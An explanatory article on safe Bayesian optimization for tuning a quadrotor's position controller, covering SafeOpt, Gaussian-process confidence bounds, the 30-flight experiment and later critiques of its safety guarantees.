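# Safe Bayesian optimization of quadrotor controllers (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2016)

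## Why is it risky to tune a controller on a real robot, and what was SafeOpt meant to do about it?

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a machine by running trials on it while keeping every trial above a minimum level of performance. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied it to a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The paper's algorithm tuned two numbers in the quadrotor's position controller over 30 test flights, and no controller it tried scored below the minimum. The paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2016, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) credits it with bringing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics.

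### What the gains do, and why engineers tune them in flight

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, on this quadrotor about 70 times a second. The rule for movement along one horizontal axis was

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

where x is the aircraft's position, r the position it should reach, ẋ its velocity, and u the tilt that the controller asks for. The two numbers k₁ and k₂ are the controller gains. They set how strongly the controller reacts to position error and to velocity.

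The experiment started with both gains set to −0.4. A quadrotor hovering one metre short of its target then receives a command of +0.4, so it tilts and accelerates towards the target. If it is half a metre short and moving towards the target at one metre per second, the position term contributes +0.2 and the velocity term −0.4. The command is therefore −0.2, and the quadrotor brakes. Good gains balance the two terms so that the quadrotor reaches the target quickly and stops there.

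Bad gains can crash a quadrotor, which is much worse than making it reach its target late. If both gains are +0.1, a quadrotor one metre short of the target tilts away from it, and the velocity term increases the tilt as it picks up speed in the wrong direction. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that positive gains certainly lead to crashes. Gains much more negative than −0.4 were also unstable. A controller that reacts very strongly to slightly outdated measurements tends to overcorrect in alternating directions.

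An engineer with an accurate model of the aircraft could calculate the best gains without flying it, but the team had no such model. Their Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 passed each tilt command to an on-board controller whose workings were proprietary, the system had delays that they could not model, and the real flight dynamics were nonlinear. In this situation, which is common, engineers use a rough model to find gains that work passably, then adjust them by hand on the machine. Some older methods of automating that adjustment assume that the system is linear, which may be why the model-based gains perform poorly in the first place. Others need gradients that are hard to estimate from noisy flights, and genetic algorithms need far too many flights.

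Each adjustment to the controller is a physical trial. In the successor paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out that failures can seriously damage a robot and its surroundings. A failed trial may also teach very little because, as Stenger and colleagues note, an operator may have to stop an unstable run early, which may leave no usable score.

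AI safety researchers call this problem safe exploration. A learning system must sometimes try actions that look worse so far in order to learn about them, and some of those actions do harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, gives the example of a robot helicopter that runs into the ground. Its designers could hard-code an escape, such as climbing whenever the helicopter gets too low, but that works well only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and list unsafe exploration among eight types of risk that the field addresses. They found relatively little research that tests such methods on physical machines.

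### Predicting the score of untried gains

The performance measure J(a) is the score that a controller with a pair of gains a earns in one test flight, with higher scores being better. The function J is unknown in advance, and each flight gives only a noisy measurement of its value for one pair of gains. Bayesian optimization is a search method for functions like this. It fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, uses the model to choose the next test, adds the new score and repeats. Choosing the next test can take a lot of computation, but extra computation is preferable to extra flights.

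The usual model is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions. It treats the unknown scores at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, and so it gives a mean prediction and a variance for every pair of gains, flown or not. After n flights at gains a₁ to aₙ, the formulas are

μₙ(a) = kₙ(a) (Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹ Ĵₙ

σₙ²(a) = k(a, a) − kₙ(a) (Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹ kₙ(a)ᵀ

Ĵₙ is the list of measured scores, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The kernel k sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated in the GP. The row kₙ(a) holds the kernel values between the new gains a and each pair of gains already flown, the matrix Kₙ holds the kernel values among the flown pairs, and I is the identity matrix.

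In the first formula, the prediction is a weighted sum of past scores. Flights with gains similar to *a* tend to get more weight. The inverted matrix corrects the weights for noise and for repetition, since two flights with almost the same gains provide almost the same information. When *a* is far from all the gains already tried, the weights approach zero and the prediction returns to the prior mean, which the quadrotor paper sets to zero.

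In the second formula, k(a, a) is the variance before any flight, and the remaining term is the amount by which the flights have reduced it. The scores Ĵₙ do not appear in the formula, so with the kernel fixed, uncertainty depends only on which parameters were tested and how noisy the measurements were. A flight reduces it by the same amount whether it goes well or badly.

The kernel carries the assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues used one from the Matérn family,

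k(a, a′) = v (1 + √3 ρ) exp(−√3 ρ)

where v is the prior variance and ρ is the distance between the two pairs of gains, divided by the length-scale. The length-scale says how far apart two inputs must be before their values become nearly unrelated. They set it to 0.05 for both gains. By this formula the correlation between two scores is 0.48 when the gains lie 0.05 apart, 0.14 at 0.10 and 0.03 at 0.15. The search covered values from −0.6 to 0.1 for each gain, a span of fourteen length-scales, so one flight informs the model about only a small patch of the possibilities. A longer length-scale would let each flight speak for more of them, and the search would need fewer flights, at a greater risk that the model is wrong about gains nobody has tried.

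### Why the standard search heads for distant gains

What remains is a rule for picking the next test. Always testing where the mean is highest tends to trap the search on a minor peak near its start. Always testing where the variance is highest spends flights on regions that have no chance of holding the maximum. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a combination called GP-UCB, for "upper confidence bound":

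choose the a that maximizes μₙ₋₁(a) + βₙσₙ₋₁(a)

The multiplier βₙ sets how much credit uncertainty earns. (They write it as a square root; the quadrotor paper uses the plain form above.)

For example, suppose the Matérn kernel has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.01, β = 2, and the first flight scores exactly zero, which is the prior mean. The predicted mean is then zero everywhere, and only the uncertainty varies.

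| Distance from the tested gains | Correlation | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.98 | −1.98 |
| 10 length-scales | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

GP-UCB uses only the upper bound, so it picks the most remote gains. If the first flight had scored well, at 0.5, GP-UCB would have picked closer gains, about 1.6 length-scales away, but their lower bound would still be −1.8. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that standard Bayesian optimization would have begun at (0.1, 0.1) on the quadrotor. That is the corner of the search range farthest from the starting gains, and the controller there is unstable.

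This is not a defect by the standard GP-UCB was designed to meet. Srinivas and colleagues bounded its cumulative regret, the sum over all tests of the gap between the best possible score and the score at the chosen input. For common kernels, the average gap shrinks towards zero as tests accumulate. A crash in the second test adds one large gap to the sum, but its effect on the average fades with later successes. That measure suits someone choosing which advertisement to show, but someone with a single quadrotor may be unable to continue testing after a crash.

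### Constraints that a search may break, and constraints that it may not

Researchers had added constraints to Bayesian optimization before SafeOpt. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, use the example of a company that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters still like. They model the constraint with a second GP and rank candidates by expected improvement multiplied by the probability of satisfying the constraint.

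Multiplying the expected improvement by the probability of meeting the constraint discourages violations without forbidding them. A candidate with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of meeting the constraint scores 3, so it ranks above one with an improvement of 2 and a 99% chance, which scores 1.98. If the candidate fails, the result helps locate the constraint boundary. Only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint with high confidence. This approach suits cookies and the experiment on tuning a neural network, where a violation could mean that a training run diverged and wasted some computing time.

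Gelbart and colleagues recognized that some boundaries are too dangerous to find by experiment. They rule out learning the limits of chemical synthesis through "trial and error explosions" in the laboratory. Their remedy is to tell the algorithm in advance which combinations explode. An engineer tuning an unfamiliar quadrotor can identify only a few obviously dangerous settings in advance.

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied optimization where the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is unknown and no test may cross it. One of their motivating problems was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury, where a badly chosen pattern can hurt the patient. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, has to ensure with high probability that performance in every test in the search stays at or above a safety threshold, written J_min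 in the quadrotor work.

### How SafeOpt certifies new gains

The user must give SafeOpt at least one input that is already known to be safe. In robotics, this can be a poor but stable controller from a simulation or from experience. Gelbart and colleagues' method doesn't need a safe starting input, because it can test unacceptable inputs while searching for a first acceptable one.

SafeOpt also needs a limit on how suddenly performance can drop. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes: between two inputs a distance d apart, the values differ by at most L times d. If l(a) is the lower confidence bound at gains a that are already in the safe set, the original algorithm certifies other gains a′ whenever

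l(a) − L · d(a, a′) ≥ J_min

Suppose that the lower bound at some tested gains is 0.3 above the threshold and that L is 2. Performance can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every point within 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 is safe to test. At a distance of 0.20, performance could be as much as 0.1 below the threshold, so SafeOpt doesn't test gains there yet, even though they may be good. If it next tests a point 0.10 away and the lower bound there is 0.26 above the threshold, every point within 0.13 of that second point is also safe, and the safe set now extends to 0.23 from the first point in that direction.

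The rule uses the lower bound, whereas GP-UCB selects gains by their upper bound. In the table above, the gains that GP-UCB ranks highest also have the worst lower bound. GP-UCB would test them because they are uncertain, but SafeOpt excludes them until nearby tests have reduced that uncertainty.

An optimizer restricted to the safe set still has to choose which point to test. Sui and colleagues tried a hybrid that picked the point with the highest upper bound among those certified safe, but it sometimes stalled because it neglected low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set, where tests would have enlarged the set. SafeOpt considers the safe points that might be the best or might help certify new points as safe, and tests the most uncertain of them. On 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each, it came closer on average to the best reachable value than the hybrid did. In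 a trial on recorded film ratings, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation to one user was a film the user had scored below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four all met the threshold. Across the whole film trial, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, though very rarely. All these tests used synthetic functions or existing data, so violations caused no injury or damage.

SafeOpt's weakness in practice is that an engineer has to specify the Lipschitz constant L for an unknown function. Doubling L to 4 in the example would cut the certified radius to 0.075 and slow the search, while setting it too low would certify unsafe gains. The quadrotor version of the algorithm drops L and determines safety from the GP's lower bound alone.

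### The best point that a safe search can reach

A search that tries only controllers it can certify as safe may never reach the best one, and no cleverer algorithm can avoid this. For example, a single gain might be safe from −0.5 to −0.3, cause crashes from −0.3 to −0.2, and be safe again from −0.2 to −0.1, where the best controller lies. A search that starts at −0.4 can extend its safe set up to the edge of the crash region but not across it. The Lipschitz rule cannot certify the gains on the far side because the performance it guarantees falls with distance from a known safe gain, so once that guarantee is too low to rule out a crash, it is too low for every gain farther away. With two gains, the search may be able to go around the unsafe region, unless that region completely surrounds the better one.

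Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against a lower target than the global maximum, the safely reachable optimum. This is the highest value in a set that begins with the known safe inputs and grows on the assumption that tests can determine the function at each input in the set to within a small error ε. The Lipschitz rule, with ε subtracted from the margin, certifies some neighbours of these inputs, then some neighbours of those, until no new input qualifies. Sui and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about the function and the noise, SafeOpt with high probability makes only safe tests and, after a finite number of them, identifies an input whose value is within ε of that optimum.

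If two safe regions are connected only by a narrow strip of gains that barely meet the safety threshold, the allowance for ε can stop the search from crossing between them, just as a gap would. The starting controller needs some margin above the threshold for the same reason. If it sits exactly on the threshold, SafeOpt cannot certify any neighbouring gains as safe, so the search cannot expand. Two engineers who tune the same aircraft from different safe starting gains can end up with different controllers, each the best that its search could reach.

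## How did the algorithm choose controllers, and what happened in flight?

In each cycle, Modified SafeOpt, the quadrotor version of the algorithm, works out which gains are safe to fly, picks one pair, flies it and adds the score to the GP. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant because they saw it as one more setting for an engineer to tune.

### One cycle of the search

Each cycle starts by computing an upper and a lower bound on the score of every pair of gains:

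uₙ(a) = μₙ₋₁(a) + βσₙ₋₁(a)

lₙ(a) = μₙ₋₁(a) − βσₙ₋₁(a)

The multiplier β was 2 in the final paper. The safe set contains all gains whose lower bound is at or above the threshold J_min, including untested gains. The algorithm recomputes the set in every cycle, so a bad score can remove gains that previously qualified.

Testing every safe pair of gains would take far too many flights, so the algorithm considers only two groups within the safe set. One group, the potential maximizers, contains the safe pairs that might still be the best. Each has an upper bound at least as high as the highest lower bound of any pair. If some pair has a lower bound of 3, a pair with bounds of 1 and 2.5 is excluded from this group, while a pair with bounds of 0.5 and 4 stays in.

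Potential expanders are safe pairs of gains that might enlarge the safe set if flown. To test a pair, the algorithm adds a hypothetical noise-free score to the data, equal to the pair's upper bound, and recalculates the lower bounds. The pair is a potential expander if at least one pair outside the safe set would then qualify as safe. The hypothetical score is deliberately optimistic, but it only affects which safe gains the quadrotor flies next, because the algorithm uses only real scores to add gains to the safe set.

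The next flight uses the potential maximizer or expander with the widest gap between its bounds. Checking for expanders is slow because each imagined score requires recalculating the GP, so Berkenkamp and colleagues added a shortcut. The algorithm first finds the most uncertain potential maximizer. It then checks only the safe gains that are more uncertain than that one, starting with the most uncertain, and stops at the first expander. This typically takes only one check.

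A one-dimensional example in the paper shows why the search needs expanders. After five evaluations, the algorithm had found a local maximum. It kept testing near the edges of the safe set, and by the thirteenth evaluation it had found the global maximum and ruled out the earlier candidates.

The search ends when the user stops it or when the widest remaining gap between upper and lower bounds is small enough. The algorithm recommends the pair of gains with the highest lower bound, so it can choose a well-tested controller over one with a slightly higher predicted score but much more uncertainty.

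### How far one good flight reaches

The kernel strongly affects how quickly the safe set grows. For example, suppose scores are in units of the prior standard deviation, the threshold is 0, and the starting gains score exactly 2 with no noise. With the Matérn kernel from the quadrotor paper and β = 2, the bounds change with distance from the start as follows.

| Distance (length-scale 0.05) | Distance (length-scale 0.1) | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
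|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.020 | 0.040 | 1.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| 0.031 | 0.062 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 2.83 |
| 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.97 | 0.88 | −0.78 | 2.72 |
| 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.28 | 0.99 | −1.70 | 2.26 |

After the first flight, with a length-scale of 0.05, the algorithm certifies as safe all gains within about 0.031 of the starting gains. That is about 60 of the 10,000 pairs on the paper's grid. With a length-scale of 0.1, the radius doubles and the algorithm certifies about 240 pairs.

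Every safe pair in this example is also a potential maximizer, and the gap between the bounds is widest at the edge of the safe set. The second flight therefore tests a pair on that edge, 0.031 from the start. If it scores 2.83, the upper bound, the safe set will reach about 0.07 from the start in that direction. If it scores 1.41, as the model predicts, the set will reach 0.05. If it scores 0, the set will not extend beyond the tested pair in that direction.

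The longer length-scale reduces the number of flights needed only if it is correct. If the true function varies as a length-scale of 0.05 implies, but the engineer enters 0.1, the algorithm will certify gains 0.062 away because it calculates only about a 2% chance that they will score below the threshold. Under the correct model, that chance is about 22%.

Even without specifying a Lipschitz constant, the engineer still had to judge how suddenly performance could fall. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the kernel implies a Lipschitz constant with high probability, which depends on the length-scales and the prior variance. They consider these settings easier to interpret than a Lipschitz constant, and recommend erring towards short length-scales and large prior and noise variances.

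### The flight test

The test manoeuvre was a one-metre change in the target position. An overhead motion capture system measured the AR.Drone's position, velocity, pitch and angular velocity while the controller flew the drone for five seconds. The algorithm tuned only the two gains for movement along the x-axis, and separate controllers stabilized the other two directions.

At each of 350 time steps, the scoring rule penalized position error, velocity, pitch, angular velocity and the size of the tilt command. The paper writes the total as

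C(a) = −Σ (xᵀQx + Ru²)

where x now stands for the list of four measured errors and motions, u is the tilt command, and Q and R are weights. A controller that gets to the target slowly accumulates position error, and one that oscillates accumulates velocity and tilt. The performance measure compares this total with that of the starting gains a₀:

J(a) = C(a) − 0.95 C(a₀)

The safety threshold J_min was 0.

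The algorithm could choose among 100 evenly spaced values for each gain. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly. The team set the length-scale to 0.05 because they expected performance to differ greatly when a gain changed by 0.05 to 0.1. They set the prior standard deviation to 5% of the starting controller's performance and the noise standard deviation to 10%. The motion capture measurements were very precise, so most of this noise allowance was for small differences in where the quadrotor started each manoeuvre.

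### Thirty flights

None of the 30 flights scored below the threshold. Together they included two and a half minutes of scored flying and covered 0.3% of the available pairs.

The search went through three rough phases. The first three flights used nearly identical gains close to the start, which gave the GP enough information to establish a safe region. Later flights were farther apart and expanded that region. Towards the end, the flights clustered around the highest predicted scores to locate the maximum more precisely. These phases result from the rule of always flying the most uncertain useful pair of gains, not from a schedule. At first, only gains near the start are in the safe set. Once the set stops growing, the only uncertainty that still matters is which controller is best.

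The plotted flight paths show that the best controller responded smoothly and clearly improved on the starting one. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Berkenkamp and colleagues give neither the winning gains nor a settling time in the text. In a short 2015 workshop version of the paper, they plot the estimated scores on a scale from 0 to 150, but readers cannot convert these into seconds or centimetres without the weights Q and R.

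The estimated performance surface was close to the quadratic bowl that standard theory predicts for a linear system, but not identical. The team attributed the difference to the quadrotor's nonlinear dynamics and to the on-board controller, whose internal states their two-gain rule ignores. This is some evidence that tuning on the real aircraft captured effects a simple linear model would have missed, although the team did not fly a controller designed from such a model for comparison.

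They also don't report a run with GP-UCB. Their statement that it would have started at the unstable gains (0.1, 0.1) holds only if the starting score is at or below the prior mean of zero. With the starting score in the table above, the upper bound is highest at a distance of 0.031 from the starting gains, which is where modified SafeOpt would fly next. Only a comparison, in simulation or in flight, could have shown whether and how soon GP-UCB would have crashed this quadrotor.

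The team also made the comparison harder for GP-UCB by leaving positive gains in the search range. They did this to show that their algorithm would avoid those gains, and they say an engineer would normally exclude gains known to be unsafe.

### How much can 30 clean flights show?

If 30 trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failing, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. Showing a failure rate below 1% in this way would require about 300 trials without a failure.

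Even this calculation is only a rough guide, because the flights were not independent. Each choice of gains depended on all the earlier scores. The first three flights were almost repeats of one another, and many of the last ones tested controllers that the GP already predicted would do well. Fewer than 30 flights tested controllers at the edge of the safe set, which were the most likely to break the threshold.

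If we instead treat the whole run as a single trial of the algorithm, the paper shows only one trial, from one starting point. A method that broke the threshold in half of its runs would still have an even chance of getting through one run without breaking it. Repeated runs with different starting gains would have been much stronger evidence than a longer single run.

The team intended the threshold to lie just below the performance of the starting controller, which was poor but stable. A controller could fall below the threshold by being slightly slow, without coming close to a crash. Thirty scores above it therefore mean that the quadrotor never flew much worse than it did at the start. That is a stricter standard than not crashing, but it does not show how the algorithm would behave with a threshold close to the point of instability.

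The workshop version of the paper says that the algorithm guarantees "system safety and stability". The final version says only that controllers scoring above the threshold are likely to be stable, since unstable ones usually score much lower over a sufficiently long flight. The weaker wording is right, because a slowly growing oscillation may barely lower a five-second score and still crash the aircraft after a minute.

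### The printed settings do not fit together

As printed, the scoring rule would have classed the starting controller as unsafe, so the experiment could not have begun. C is the negative of a cost, so it is negative for any real flight. Suppose the starting controller has C(a₀) = −100. Its score is then −100 + 95 = −5, which is below the threshold of 0. Only controllers with at least 5% less cost than the starting one would count as safe.

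Judging by the text around the formula, Berkenkamp and colleagues want the starting controller to perform somewhat above the threshold. The workshop version suggests setting the threshold at 95% of the starting performance, which gives that margin only when performance is positive. If the starting performance is −100, the threshold becomes −95, which is higher. A factor of 1.05 would instead put the threshold at −105, so the starting controller would score +5 and have the intended margin.

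Even with that correction, the GP settings pose a second problem. If the 5% and 10% refer to the size of C(a₀), the prior standard deviation in this example is 5 and the noise standard deviation is 10. With that much noise, a first score of +5 raises the prediction from 0 to only 1, with a standard deviation of 4.47. The lower bound is then 1 − 2 × 4.47 = −7.9, or about −0.079 times the size of C(a₀), so the starting controller would fail the safety test and the safe set would be empty. Swapping the two percentages still gives a negative lower bound, −4.9. With the percentages as printed, the lower bound would rise above zero only after 20 flights with the starting gains, all scoring +5.

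The final paper defines the percentages relative to J(a₀), which is 5 in the corrected example. The prior standard deviation is then 0.25 and the first lower bound is about +0.55, so the search could start. But the starting score would be 20 prior standard deviations from the prior mean, whereas according to the paper, scores under this kernel lie within three standard deviations of it with high probability.

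The value of β is also uncertain. The workshop version uses bounds of three standard deviations and the final paper uses two, but they appear to report the same run, since both describe 30 flights with the same gains, grid, manoeuvre and phases. A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious. In the worked example, raising β from 2 to 3 shrinks the first certified radius from 0.031 to 0.021.

The values used in the quadrotor flights can't be determined from SafeOpt, the general software library that the team released. Its documentation gives a default β of 2, but the package description for version 0.14, *Safe Bayesian optimization*, gives 3. In both, the user has to supply the GP and the threshold. The library's *2d example* optimizes a randomly generated function with a different kernel and a length-scale of 1. An engineer who wants to repeat the experiment therefore has to choose the score's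 scale, the noise level and β, which determine how cautious the search will be. The uncertainty about these values is not evidence that a flight broke the threshold.

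## What does the safety guarantee assume, and how well do the assumptions hold?

In the successor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that every test in a modified SafeOpt search is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer chooses δ, the accepted risk that the search includes at least one unsafe test. The proof assumes a safe starting controller, a suitable kernel, a known limit on the complexity of the performance measure, and noise that rarely takes extreme values. It also requires wider confidence bounds than the team used in flight.

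### What the proof needs

For a search with one unknown function J, the multiplier in the confidence bounds is

β = B + 4σ√(γₙ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

According to Lemma 1, J then stays between its bounds at every pair of gains and after every test, with probability at least 1 − δ. Lemma 2, the safety result, follows because the algorithm tests only gains whose lower bound is at or above J_min. As long as J stays within its bounds, every tested controller therefore scores at least J_min.

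B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of J. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, each centred on a different pair of gains aᵢ and multiplied by a weight αᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The norm of a function built in this way is

‖J‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ))

Functions that take large values or change abruptly have large norms. With the Matérn kernel and a prior variance of 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.0. If it falls that far within a tenth of a length-scale, the norm is at least 12.2. A controller's score may drop this sharply where the aircraft becomes unstable, so the norm bound B has to be large enough to cover such a drop.

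The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is the noise level σ. The term γₙ₋₁ is the most information that n − 1 noisy tests could give about J under the GP model. It grows with the number of tests, though less than proportionally for common kernels. Lowering the accepted risk δ has little effect by comparison, since going from 1% to 0.1% raises ln(1/δ) only from 4.6 to 6.9.

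The probability in Lemma 1 comes entirely from the noise. J is a fixed function that an adversary could have chosen, as long as its norm does not exceed B. This makes the result strong, but it also means the result depends heavily on B.

For the version of the algorithm that uses a Lipschitz constant, Theorem 1 also guarantees that, after enough tests, the recommended gains score within ε of the safely reachable optimum. If the search can reach 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs on the quadrotor grid, and an error of one noise standard deviation is acceptable, the theorem requires more than 11,000 tests. Dropping the Lipschitz constant keeps the safety guarantee but loses this performance guarantee, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found it difficult to prove that the simpler version explores everything it could safely reach. Even with the Lipschitz constant, 30 flights would have been far too few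 for the performance guarantee to apply.

### What β = 2 promises

The quadrotor flew with β = 2, which the formula does not support. If scores are in units of the noise standard deviation and δ is 1%, the second term alone is 4√(1 + 4.6) = 9.5 before the first flight. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter formula, in which that term starts at 3.0 if the GP's noise setting is correct. Even this formula allows β = 2 only if δ is above 13.5%, because at 13.5% the term is already 2 before B is added. Bounds narrower than those given by either formula may still hold, but the proof does not cover them.

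In the successor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that using a constant β gives up part of the guarantee. They say it roughly limits the risk of failure per test rather than over the whole search.

Calculating that risk requires treating J as a random draw from the GP, an assumption that Lemma 1 does not require. If the kernel and noise settings are right, a pair of gains whose lower bound lies exactly on the threshold has a 2.3% chance of scoring below it. Over 30 such tests, the chance of at least one failure is at most 68%, the sum of the individual chances, and would be 50% if the tests were independent.

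The real risk is usually much lower because most tests are not at the edge of the safe set. If the predicted score is three standard deviations above the threshold, the chance of falling below it is 0.13%, and at four it is 0.003%. The sum of 68% also overstates the risk because it counts a search with two failures twice. These estimates still depend on the GP's predictions being accurate for untested gains.

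### The kernel replaces the Lipschitz constant

The kernel still implies a Lipschitz constant, and B makes it possible to calculate it. A function with norm B can change by at most B√(2(k(a, a) − k(a, a′))) between gains a and a′. For the Matérn kernel, this implies a Lipschitz constant of

L = √3 · B · κ / ℓ

where κ is the prior standard deviation and ℓ the length-scale. With κ = 1, ℓ = 0.05 and B = 2, performance can fall by up to 0.69 when a gain changes by 0.01. For the same B, doubling the length-scale halves that limit. An engineer who enters too long a length-scale or too small a prior deviation therefore makes the same kind of mistake as one who sets L too low, and the algorithm can certify unsafe gains.

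Fiedler and colleagues tested this mistake on synthetic functions by making the GP's length-scale four times too long. Although they used their valid formula for β instead of a constant, they report unsafe tests in 12.57% of all runs. The exact rate is doubtful, because they also report 943 failures in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, and the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average. Even so, the valid formula for β did not make up for the wrong kernel.

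Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend cautious settings, even if they require more flights, and they fixed the settings before the experiment. The usual alternative, maximum likelihood, picks the settings under which the data so far are most probable. In the successor paper, they argue that this is unreliable when the model is also used to choose the data, and that the resulting bounds may not contain the true function. For example, if the first few flights use nearly identical gains and get similar scores, maximum likelihood may pick a long length-scale. The algorithm would then classify distant gains as safe based on flights that revealed almost nothing about them.

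### When a good score hides a dangerous controller

The theorem guarantees only that scores stay above the threshold. Whether that prevents a crash depends on how the engineer defines the score, and a later experiment on the same type of quadrotor showed that a poor definition can be dangerous.

For that experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the two-gain controller with a nonlinear one, which first computes the acceleration that the aircraft should have:

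commanded acceleration = (r − x)/τ² + 2ζ(ṙ − ẋ)/τ

where r is the target position and x the actual one. The algorithm tuned the time constant τ, which sets how quickly the controller tries to remove an error, and the damping ratio ζ, which sets how strongly it resists overshooting. The search started at τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. The task was again a one-metre step lasting five seconds, but the score now measured only the position error.

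With a safety threshold on this score alone, the algorithm classified time constants down to 0.3 as safe. Lowering the time constant from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the controller react nine times as strongly to a position error. Such a controller may reach the target quickly, but it also amplifies measurement noise. The team aborted the run after a serious crash.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause attribute the crash to the score, which did not penalize violent motion. The confidence bounds on the score may also have failed, because a crash would normally cause a large position error and so a score below the threshold, but the paper does not give the score for that flight.

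The team then added a second constraint that limited the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. The step is hard to fly at less than 0.4, so even acceptable flights came close to the limit. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it broke either constraint. Its search showed that more damping allowed a slightly shorter time constant without excessive rotation.

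The score in the original experiment had also penalized velocity, tilt, rotation and control effort, so an aggressive controller would have lost points for the motions that tend to precede a crash. The later crash therefore doesn't undermine the result of the 30 flights, but an engineer who reuses the method with a different score can't expect the same protection. Choosing measurements that indicate danger takes knowledge of the aircraft that isn't built into the algorithm.

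### How often the bounds fail in simulation

Other teams also used constants in place of the formula, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 synthetic functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 tests per run. Where they used the formula, they set the target risk δ to 1%. Final performance in the table is the function's value at the recommended input, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

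| Method | Runs that did not start | Runs with an unsafe test | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

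When B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, was set to the correct value, SafeOpt made no unsafe test in a million runs, but almost a third of the runs did not start. Doubling B as a precaution more than doubled that share. Setting B too low led to unsafe tests, and on the worst function 13% of runs included one, compared with a target of 1%.

On the quadrotor grid, a cautiously large B can stop the search. If the starting gains again score two prior standard deviations above the threshold and there is no noise, the second term of β disappears, so β equals B. With β = 2, the first flight certifies gains up to 0.031 away. With B = 10, that distance shrinks to 0.006, less than the 0.007 gap between neighbouring values on the grid, so the search would never leave its starting controller.

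The rates in the table don't estimate the risk to the quadrotor, because Fiedler and colleagues tested the original SafeOpt with a valid Lipschitz constant, calculated from the known functions, while the quadrotor experiments used none. Their paper also highlights a function on which β = 2 led to unsafe tests in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. That matches the rate for the worst of the 100 functions in the table, whereas the average is about one run in 25. An average failure rate of 4% might be tolerable for a cheap drone that can be repaired, but not for a medical device. An engineer also can't tell beforehand whether a machine will resemble the average function or the worst one.

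The criticism of B is harder to answer than the criticism of β = 2. An engineer can replace β = 2 with the formula for β, but the formula requires a number for B. Mathematicians can describe the norm that B limits in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid variation. But in the journal version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody can yet turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit on the norm, except in trivial cases.

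### Replacing B with a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the GP out of the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies new gains a′ from a measured score y at gains a whenever

y − E − L · d(a, a′) ≥ J_min

where E is the largest possible measurement error. This is SafeOpt's original rule with y − E in place of the GP's lower bound. If a flight scores 0.4 above the threshold and E is 0.1, the true score is at least 0.3 above it.

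The GP still chooses which safe gains to test, so a poor kernel or a small β can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe. If L and E are correct, every test is certain to be safe, not just likely to be. However, LoSBO has not been proven to explore well, and its inventors suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions, although they did not see this in their experiments.

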